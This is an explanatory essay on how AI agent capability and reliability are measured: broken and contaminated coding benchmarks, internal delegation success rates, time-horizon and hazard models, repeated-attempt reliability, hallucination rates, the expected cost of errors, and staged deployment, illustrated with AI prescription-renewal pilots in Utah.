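METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, since better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. It also does not treat the study as a fair comparison with human developers, who normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections, while the models got one attempt. It still thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models. The conditions were not entirely realistic, because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. Newer models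 may do better. But the study shows that, for the models it covers, a score of 60% did not mean that the model could resolve 60% of a project's problems to its maintainers' satisfaction.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified is based on publicly available fixes to open-source projects, so a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI concluded that this contamination, together with design flaws, had left the benchmark with no meaningful signal about coding ability. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on that benchmark also rose fast, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

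OpenAI later audited the successor as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each of these in its original code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

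Some tests lower scores by rejecting working code over details the instructions never mentioned. Others raise scores by checking so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, well under a third of the tasks they considered broken, so most of the faults probably lowered scores.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, but the top score of 80.3% means passing 587. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests could account for many of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code. The benchmark could easily have understated the abilities of weaker models and overstated those of the strongest.

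### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Human graders avoid some of these problems, but their verdicts depend on the question they answer. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 illustrate this well.

For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and to supply a finished version. The model gets the request with any reference files and makes one attempt. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare its work with the human version without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results: graders preferred its work or declared a tie 47.6% of the time. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

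The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The average project took nearly 29 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

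The first results in both cases come from models of the same period, so progress in AI cannot explain the nineteenfold difference. The freelance projects are longer, and one corrupted file can make a whole project fail. Many also require video or 3D models, which agents of that time handled badly.

The graders also answered different questions. In GDPval, a memo slightly worse than the human version loses even if a client would happily use it, and a tie with a mediocre human version counts as a success. The GDPval figure is therefore not the share of tasks a firm could hand over. The 2.5% from the Remote Labor Index doesn't describe office work in general either, because most offices do little animation. A law firm would learn more from the legal tasks in GDPval, and a design studio more from the Remote Labor Index, provided they looked up results for current models.

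### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company can also measure, without using a benchmark, how often AI succeeds at the tasks its own staff assign. OpenAI published such figures in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working for OpenAI's researchers in October completed without human intervention 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

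OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier reviews the sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome the classifier can't determine. If most of these are failures, the published success rates are too high. The classifier may well also accept work that the researcher who has to use it would reject, much as SWE-bench's tests passed code that maintainers would have rejected.

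OpenAI compared March and October using an updated method, and it warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varies between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. A researcher who split requests evenly between the two would see 52% succeed. If three-quarters of the requests were for monitoring, 65.5% would succeed, with no change in the agents.

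The shift could also have hidden some progress. In September OpenAI reported that its staff were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

Success without intervention is a demanding standard, since an agent that needs a single correction may still save most of a day. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one intervention. In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of under a day only because the intern works under human direction.

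Researchers evidently find the agents valuable anyway. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey that asked 101 people what they would give up in exchange for three months with frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

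Anthropic's figure looks comparable but measures the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude led. Anthropic estimated this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Naam's comparison with horizon forecasts

Naam compares OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, into METR's hours gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times the estimate for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and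 41. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by factors of 111 and 114. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Twelve minutes may look odd when agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, but GPT-5's 80% horizon was likewise far shorter than its 50% one. METR's logistic curve gives a rough check. Placing each of OpenAI's two bands at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and running the curve through both points gives these horizons:

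| OpenAI's delegated tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's. But the 50% horizon has grown 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon has barely changed. Looking only at the 80% horizon therefore misses this rapid progress. The 80% figures are also uncertain because they are far below the length of the shortest task in either band.

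The gap is also larger at 80% success than at 50%, but it exists at both. Naam's ratio of 33 implies that OpenAI's models would have an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours on METR's scale. If their slope matched the one METR found for GPT-5, their 50% horizon would be around 36 hours, still about 16 times the figure in the table.

Naam's critics question the index because the forecast horizons in the comparison were converted from index scores, not measured by METR. Hours rise steeply with the index, so a modest error in the score produces a large error in hours. Correcting such an error could shrink the gap considerably, but an error of more than tenfold would be surprising. Others suggest Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the figure of 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models available, but not the 33, which compares matched models.

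Another objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. Researchers ask for analyses of data that turn out to be missing, or for fixes to things that can't be fixed, and benchmark builders try to remove such tasks. If a quarter of the tasks in both of OpenAI's October bands were impossible, success on the rest would be 61% and 47%, and the same curve would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes instead of 16. That assumption is plausible and changes the estimate a lot, but most of the 33-fold gap would remain.

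The two sets of tasks were also chosen differently. METR needs tasks that a program can grade, which Naam considers a bias towards clearly defined work. OpenAI's researchers delegate whatever suits them, perhaps including problems they are stuck on. The time estimates may not be comparable either. METR timed people who were new to each task, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as considerably longer on METR's scale.

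Together these differences could explain a good part of the gap, and Naam's data don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But the data are strong evidence against reading a 26.7-hour horizon as a prediction that researchers can give an agent a day's work and expect the agent to finish it.

### Evidence for real work

The most direct evidence for a claim about some kind of work comes from testing on a random sample of that work. Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether an agent can answer its clients' tax questions. It randomly draws 200 requests from the past year, before anyone knows which ones the agent handles well, and gives the agent the same files as its staff and a way to ask questions. The partners who normally sign off answers judge the agent's answers mixed with staff answers, without being told which are which. A success rate near 50% would be accurate to within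 about seven percentage points. The firm also needs enough staff answers, or its baseline will be imprecise, as METR's was with 47 patches.

To measure progress, the firm runs each new model on the same sample. OpenAI could give October's agents the requests from March to separate improvements in the agents from changes in what people delegate to them. Old requests may leak into training data, so it helps to add new ones and check whether scores on the old and new requests diverge.

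If the agent does badly, somebody should read the failures before concluding that it can't do the work. The cause may be a missing tool or an unanswerable request, which is usually easy to fix, and the agent can then try again.

A claim about a whole occupation requires this kind of testing across the tasks that take up most of its working hours. For 715 of the 923 occupations on its map, Mercor found no task with five benchmark prompts.

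## From average success to dependable performance

Suppose the agent answers 80% of the clients' questions acceptably in the accounting firm's test. It may have an 80% chance of success on every question, so any answer could be a bad one. Or it may always succeed on 80% of the questions and always fail on the rest, perhaps because those involve trusts or foreign income. If the firm tries each question only once, it can't tell which is true.

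The consistent agent is easier to manage if the firm can recognise the questions it fails on, because staff can take those and leave the rest to the agent. If nobody can recognise them, asking again just produces the same wrong answer. Asking again does help with an erratic agent, because if its attempts are independent, the majority answer from five of them will be right at least 94% of the time.

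Real models fall somewhere in between. Near its time horizon, GPT-5 always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and sometimes completes the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

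### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers separate these patterns with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. The last row of the table assumes that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed.

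| Pattern of success | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Thirds, like GPT-5 near its horizon | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts matter little and something reliable, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, picks out the successes. It also suits measuring what an attacker who can keep trying might achieve. For an agent that issues refunds all day with nobody checking, pass^k is the better measure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes one agent benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, that gives credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed.

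Testers usually run a few more attempts than they need and calculate both measures from the results. If a model succeeds on five of six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six. Only five of those sets leave out the failed attempt, so the estimated chance that all four attempts succeed is one third.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied these measures to questions that people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question and estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a family, four per question.

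The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On average, they passed all 16 attempts for 86% of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one attempt and 97.5% on four attempts at the same question, so it failed on nearly the same questions every time. It passed all 16 attempts 92.4% of the time, compared with about 70% ($0.978^{16}$) if its failures had been random. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from variation between attempts.

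Even consistent failures were hard to predict. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its near-copies, and most families with a failure had just one troublesome question. A model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture may therefore miscount them in the next. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so using a second model to check the first may give less protection than expected.

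Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its all-16 score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used while writing it got it wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability on everyday requests. It also doesn't show that models are less dependable than people. Human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody tested them on 16 attempts. A person with a 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 independent attempts would get them all right about 21% of the time.

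### How errors compound

Many tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time. To complete the 50-step task 95% of the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% on each step.

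This calculation assumes that nobody repairs an error, but agents often do. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent with a 5% error rate fixes four-fifths of its errors before moving on, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Mistakes that produce no error message, such as a plausible figure copied from the wrong year, still compound.

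The calculation also assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a model multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. The open model Qwen3-8B made eight attempts at each of 100 chains. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when Zhao extended the chain from 48 steps to 96.

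For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the rest as a new task, errors returned to the rate of a short task. Dividing a long job into stages may therefore make it more dependable, provided there is a way to check the result of each stage. The tasks were arithmetic exercises without tools, so agents may behave differently.

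### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. In statistics, a hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human work a task contains. The chance of completing a task of length $t+u$ is then the chance of completing $t$ multiplied by the chance of completing $u$, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Only an exponential curve behaves this way. Since success is 50% at the horizon $h$, the curve must be

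$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Rearranging gives the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate:

$$t = h \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, this gives horizons of 12.9 hours at 80% success, 6.1 hours at 90%, 35 minutes at 99% and about three and a half minutes at 99.9%.

Ord found that this curve fit METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. A constant hazard predicts that an AI model's 80% horizon will be about a third (0.32) as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons only a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

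In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is lower. Every model's estimated $k$ was below 1, mostly near 0.6, while people's was about 0.37. Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard means a higher success rate on tasks beyond the 50% horizon but a lower one on shorter tasks, which are the ones a firm would want to delegate.

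Zhao argues that METR's curve doesn't show that hazards fall within a task, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete about 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of 20-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling their length would square the success rate, and the agent would complete about 6% of the 20-hour tasks. The combined curve therefore makes the hazard appear to fall even though it is constant on every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within tasks.

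If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard were constant, succeeding on four attempts out of four would be as difficult as completing one task four times as long, so the horizon for succeeding on all four would be a quarter of the usual one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which that horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, as one would expect if failures cluster on particular tasks. Zhao's own reanalysis found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models. But this reading of the results assumes that steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, and the arithmetic experiments show that this can be false.

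For a firm, the choice of curve matters most at high success rates. This table compares the three curves for the same 40-hour horizon. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.8, roughly GPT-5's, and the Weibull has a $k$ of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 7.1 hours | 6.0 hours |
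| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |

The estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80% and 17 at 99%. The gap between the last two columns depends on the fitted values, and Ord cites a 20-fold gap at 99%. Since the logistic and Weibull curves fit the existing data about equally well, a 50% horizon is very weak evidence of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

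### Demonstrating 99% success

To find out whether an agent succeeds 99% of the time, somebody has to count failures in a large number of trials. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with one.

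Claude Opus 5's 20 successes on Barton's accounting tasks can at best rule out failure rates above 14%, and they came from only four tasks. If a model that solves a task once always solves it, the 20 successes count as only four trials, which rule out only failure rates above 53%. The model may be far more dependable than that, but these results can't show it.

The trials therefore have to be varied. In the January post for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible, a model that solved all the others would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. Existing benchmarks fall far short of this standard. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken, and an audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline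 tasks in τ-bench, a widely used simulation of customer service.

Some industries require far more than 99% reliability. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing through trials alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

### Recognising likely failures

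Because of the errors in τ-bench, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used only its 26 sound tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They also used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks such as web research. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the data format.

Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability and safety. For a task that an agent completes a share $\hat{p}$ of the time, they define the consistency of its outcomes as

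$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The accounting firm's erratic agent would score 0.36 and its consistent agent 1, although an agent that failed every task would also score 1.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents generally coped with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

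Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports still don't help a user decide which answers to check. For that, the agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures. Calibration has improved noticeably. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

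These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and the newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that variation between attempts can almost disappear, at least on single questions. Higher accuracy also eventually limits inconsistency, since an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts rarely gets a different result.

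How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the code. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system.

Failures are also easier to recognise when a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Most tests don't penalise wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis (2025)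 argued that this encourages developers to train models that attempt every question.

Rates still differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The lowest rates it lists include 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Yet on Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra passed all 16 attempts for 83% of families, compared with 77% for Argon.

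Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a 51% hallucination rate, also gives about 20 wrong answers, a quarter of all the answers it gives. The second, with a 4% rate, gives one or two wrong answers, fewer than 3% of its total. The second model's user has to look up nearly 40 answers elsewhere, but knows which ones. Guessing does less harm in programming because running the code can expose many of the failures, so Artificial Analysis considers programming attempts useful even when they might not work.

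## The cost of errors and the decision to deploy

An accounting firm that knows how often its agent fails still has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use. A wrong answer about a client's tax may lead to an apology or to a lawsuit. No single success rate makes a system ready for use, because the decision also depends on how serious the errors are, how many a partner spots before they reach the client, and how often the accountants who now do the work make mistakes.

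### The expected cost of a task

Suppose the agent attempts every task and a person checks every result. The average cost of a task is then

$$C = a + c + (1-p)\,[(1-u)H + uL]$$

Here $a$ is the cost of running the agent, $c$ is the cost of the check and $p$ is the agent's success rate. When the agent fails, the checker usually catches the error, and a person redoes the task at cost $H$. The checker misses a share $u$ of the errors, and each missed error causes a loss $L$, which includes harm to clients. A firm that counts only the part of the loss it bears will start using the agent too early.

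In an invented example of the formula, running the agent costs \$1, checking its work costs \$15, and a person can do the task for \$100. The agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the checker misses a fifth of its errors. In every 100 tasks, a person redoes eight and two go out with errors. If a missed error costs \$2,000, the average cost per task is \$64, made up of \$16 for the agent and the check, \$8 for redone work and \$40 for missed errors. If a missed error costs \$10,000, the average rises to \$224, more than twice what a person charges, even though the agent's accuracy is unchanged.

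Setting $C$ equal to $H$ gives the success rate at which the agent and the person cost the same:

$$p = 1 - \frac{H - a - c}{(1-u)H + uL}$$

With these figures the agent must succeed 82.5% of the time when a missed error costs \$2,000, about 96% when it costs \$10,000, and 99.6% when it costs \$100,000.

### People make mistakes too

This comparison favors the accountant by assuming they make no errors. If 2% of the accountant's answers are wrong and nobody checks them, a task where an error loses \$10,000 costs \$300 on average, and the agent is cheaper at \$224. But that favors the agent, because its work is checked and the accountant's isn't. With the same \$15 check, which again misses a fifth of the errors, the accountant's cost falls to about \$157.

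| Loss from a missed error | Success rate needed if the person never errs | If the person errs 2% of the time, unchecked | If the person errs 2% of the time, with the same check |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$2,000 | 82.5% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| \$10,000 | 96.0% | 86.3% | 93.2% |
| \$100,000 | 99.6% | 89.6% | 97.5% |

As the loss from an error grows, the cost of labour matters less, and the comparison increasingly depends on which arrangement lets fewer errors through. A firm that demands 99.6% because the stakes are high, without measuring its own staff's error rate, may reject a system that would make fewer costly mistakes than its staff do. It may also approve a bad system by comparing checked AI work with unchecked human work. In the table, all redone work is assumed to be correct, which slightly favours the agent.

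### What checking costs and what it catches

These results depend heavily on the check costing \$15. With a \$2,000 loss and a 90% success rate, the agent stops saving money once the check costs more than \$51. If the check costs \$80, even a perfect agent saves only \$19 a task.

A computer can check some work with almost no human effort, by running software tests or verifying a formal proof. Advice is harder to check. To notice that the agent in Surge AI's tax example had not warned Anna about her 2027 deadline, a reviewer would have to know the rule, look up when she moved out and work out the date, which is most of what it takes to answer the question. When an AI collects the information for a prescription renewal, the doctor who approves it still has to decide whether the patient should keep taking the drug.

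Checking everything is worthwhile only if

$$c < (1-p)(1-u)(L-H)$$

The right-hand side is the share of tasks on which the check catches an error, multiplied by what each catch saves. For the agent with a 90% success rate and a \$2,000 loss, checking saves \$152 a task and costs \$15. At 99% success it saves \$15.20, barely more than it costs. A firm with a better agent might check only low-confidence answers, provided the agent's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

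The value of $u$ can also change as the agent improves. People who check a long run of good work tend to pay less attention to it, which psychologists call automation complacency. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 90% to 98%, and the checker responds by approving everything. Two answers in every 100 still go out wrong, and with a \$10,000 loss the cost per task falls only from \$224 to \$216. The firm can test for this by planting known errors among the agent's answers and counting how many the checker catches.

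Experts don't always catch a model's errors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. It also cites a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than either group. These doctors may have rejected good advice as well as accepted bad advice, so the results don't give a value for $u$, but they do undermine the assumption that adding an expert to a system always improves its output.

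### Rare losses and shared errors

The formula uses an average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 missed errors cost \$1,000 each and the other costs \$5 million. The average is then about \$6,000, and the agent with a 90% success rate costs \$144 a task, more than the person's \$100. A pilot of 500 tasks would contain about ten missed errors, with only a 1% chance of including a \$5 million one. The firm would almost certainly conclude that a missed error costs \$1,000 and that the agent costs \$44 a task.

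Running more pilot tasks helps only slowly. The firm can usually do more by keeping the agent away from work where an error could be ruinous, for example by excluding estates above a certain value. This caps $L$ even if the agent doesn't improve. If a \$5 million loss would close the firm, the firm also has reason to avoid that risk even when the average cost looks favourable.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Imagine that a new tax rule affects 1,000 clients, each with a different accountant, and that each accountant has an independent 2% chance of misreading it. About 20 clients will get bad advice, and rarely more than 30. If one model with a 2% chance of misreading the rule advises all of them, the expected number is still 20, but probably either nobody gets bad advice or all 1,000 do.

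Shared errors are easier to find because anyone who checks a few of the 1,000 answers will see the problem. A correction can also reach every copy at once. Shared errors do the most damage when it happens before anyone checks the answers.

### Five stages of evidence

No single study can supply all the quantities in the formula. An organisation can estimate them in stages, exposing more people to the system only as the evidence improves.

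| Stage | What the organisation does | What it can learn | Decision the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the system on stored cases with known answers | Success rate on those cases | Whether to try it on current work |
| Silent trial | Runs it on live cases without showing anyone the output | Success rate on current cases, with their gaps and oddities | Whether to let staff use it under supervision |
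| Supervised pilot | Has a person approve each output before it takes effect | Cost of checking, kinds of error, how people use the system | Whether to relax the checks on the same kind of work |
| Randomised trial | Assigns people or sites by chance to work with or without it | Difference in results from current practice | Whether to adopt it in similar settings |
| Monitoring after release | Records outcomes and near misses, with the power to stop | Rare losses, shared errors, changes over time | Whether to continue, narrow or withdraw it |

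A silent trial shows what the agent would have answered with the records available at the time, at no risk to the client, but it can't show what staff would have done with the answer. A supervised pilot can show how staff use the answers, but it measures how many errors the checker misses only if someone plants errors or reviews the checker's approvals.

Not every use needs all five stages. An agent that drafts internal meeting notes can go from a short test to ordinary use, because a bad draft wastes only a few minutes. Where errors can injure people, the later stages have repeatedly revealed problems that the earlier ones missed.

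### When the public does the checking

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, models working alone identified 95% of conditions, but people using them identified only about a third. No test of the models alone could have produced this result. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. They asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and to rate what the patient should do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

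The control group did significantly better than the people with a model at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, but every group was wrong more than half the time.

Even alone, the models recommended the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. That recommendation matters more than the diagnosis because it determines whether the patient gets care in time. Sending someone with a cold to hospital wastes an afternoon, which is far less serious than delaying urgent care. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a kind of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the condition was.

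Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home is also the only person checking the advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants gave as their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little to filter out the bad suggestions. They also left out information the models needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message described only part of the case.

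Two cheaper tests did little to predict this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

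The results are a strong reason not to have offered those three models to the public as medical advisers in that form, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which may be much better at asking for missing details. A developer can find out whether newer models are better at this by repeating the experiment, and Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of user testing before any public release. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and real patients might behave differently because of worry and pain.

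### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has waived some of its rules so that Doctronic can use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at \$4 per renewal for the patient. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules require a clinician, and physicians review a random sample of its decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

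The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs under a similar agreement, to reach more than 98% agreement between its AI and physicians in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. A system could pass the first threshold with four disagreements, but its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. It could pass the second with nine, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%. These thresholds are a sensible way to catch common errors, but they can't rule out rare ones. Even if none of the 1,250 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in 400.

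The pilots therefore also limit how much harm an error can do. The AI can't prescribe controlled substances or change a dose, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, but only for creams and other topical treatments and not for severe cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them. In the third, they review a weekly sample.

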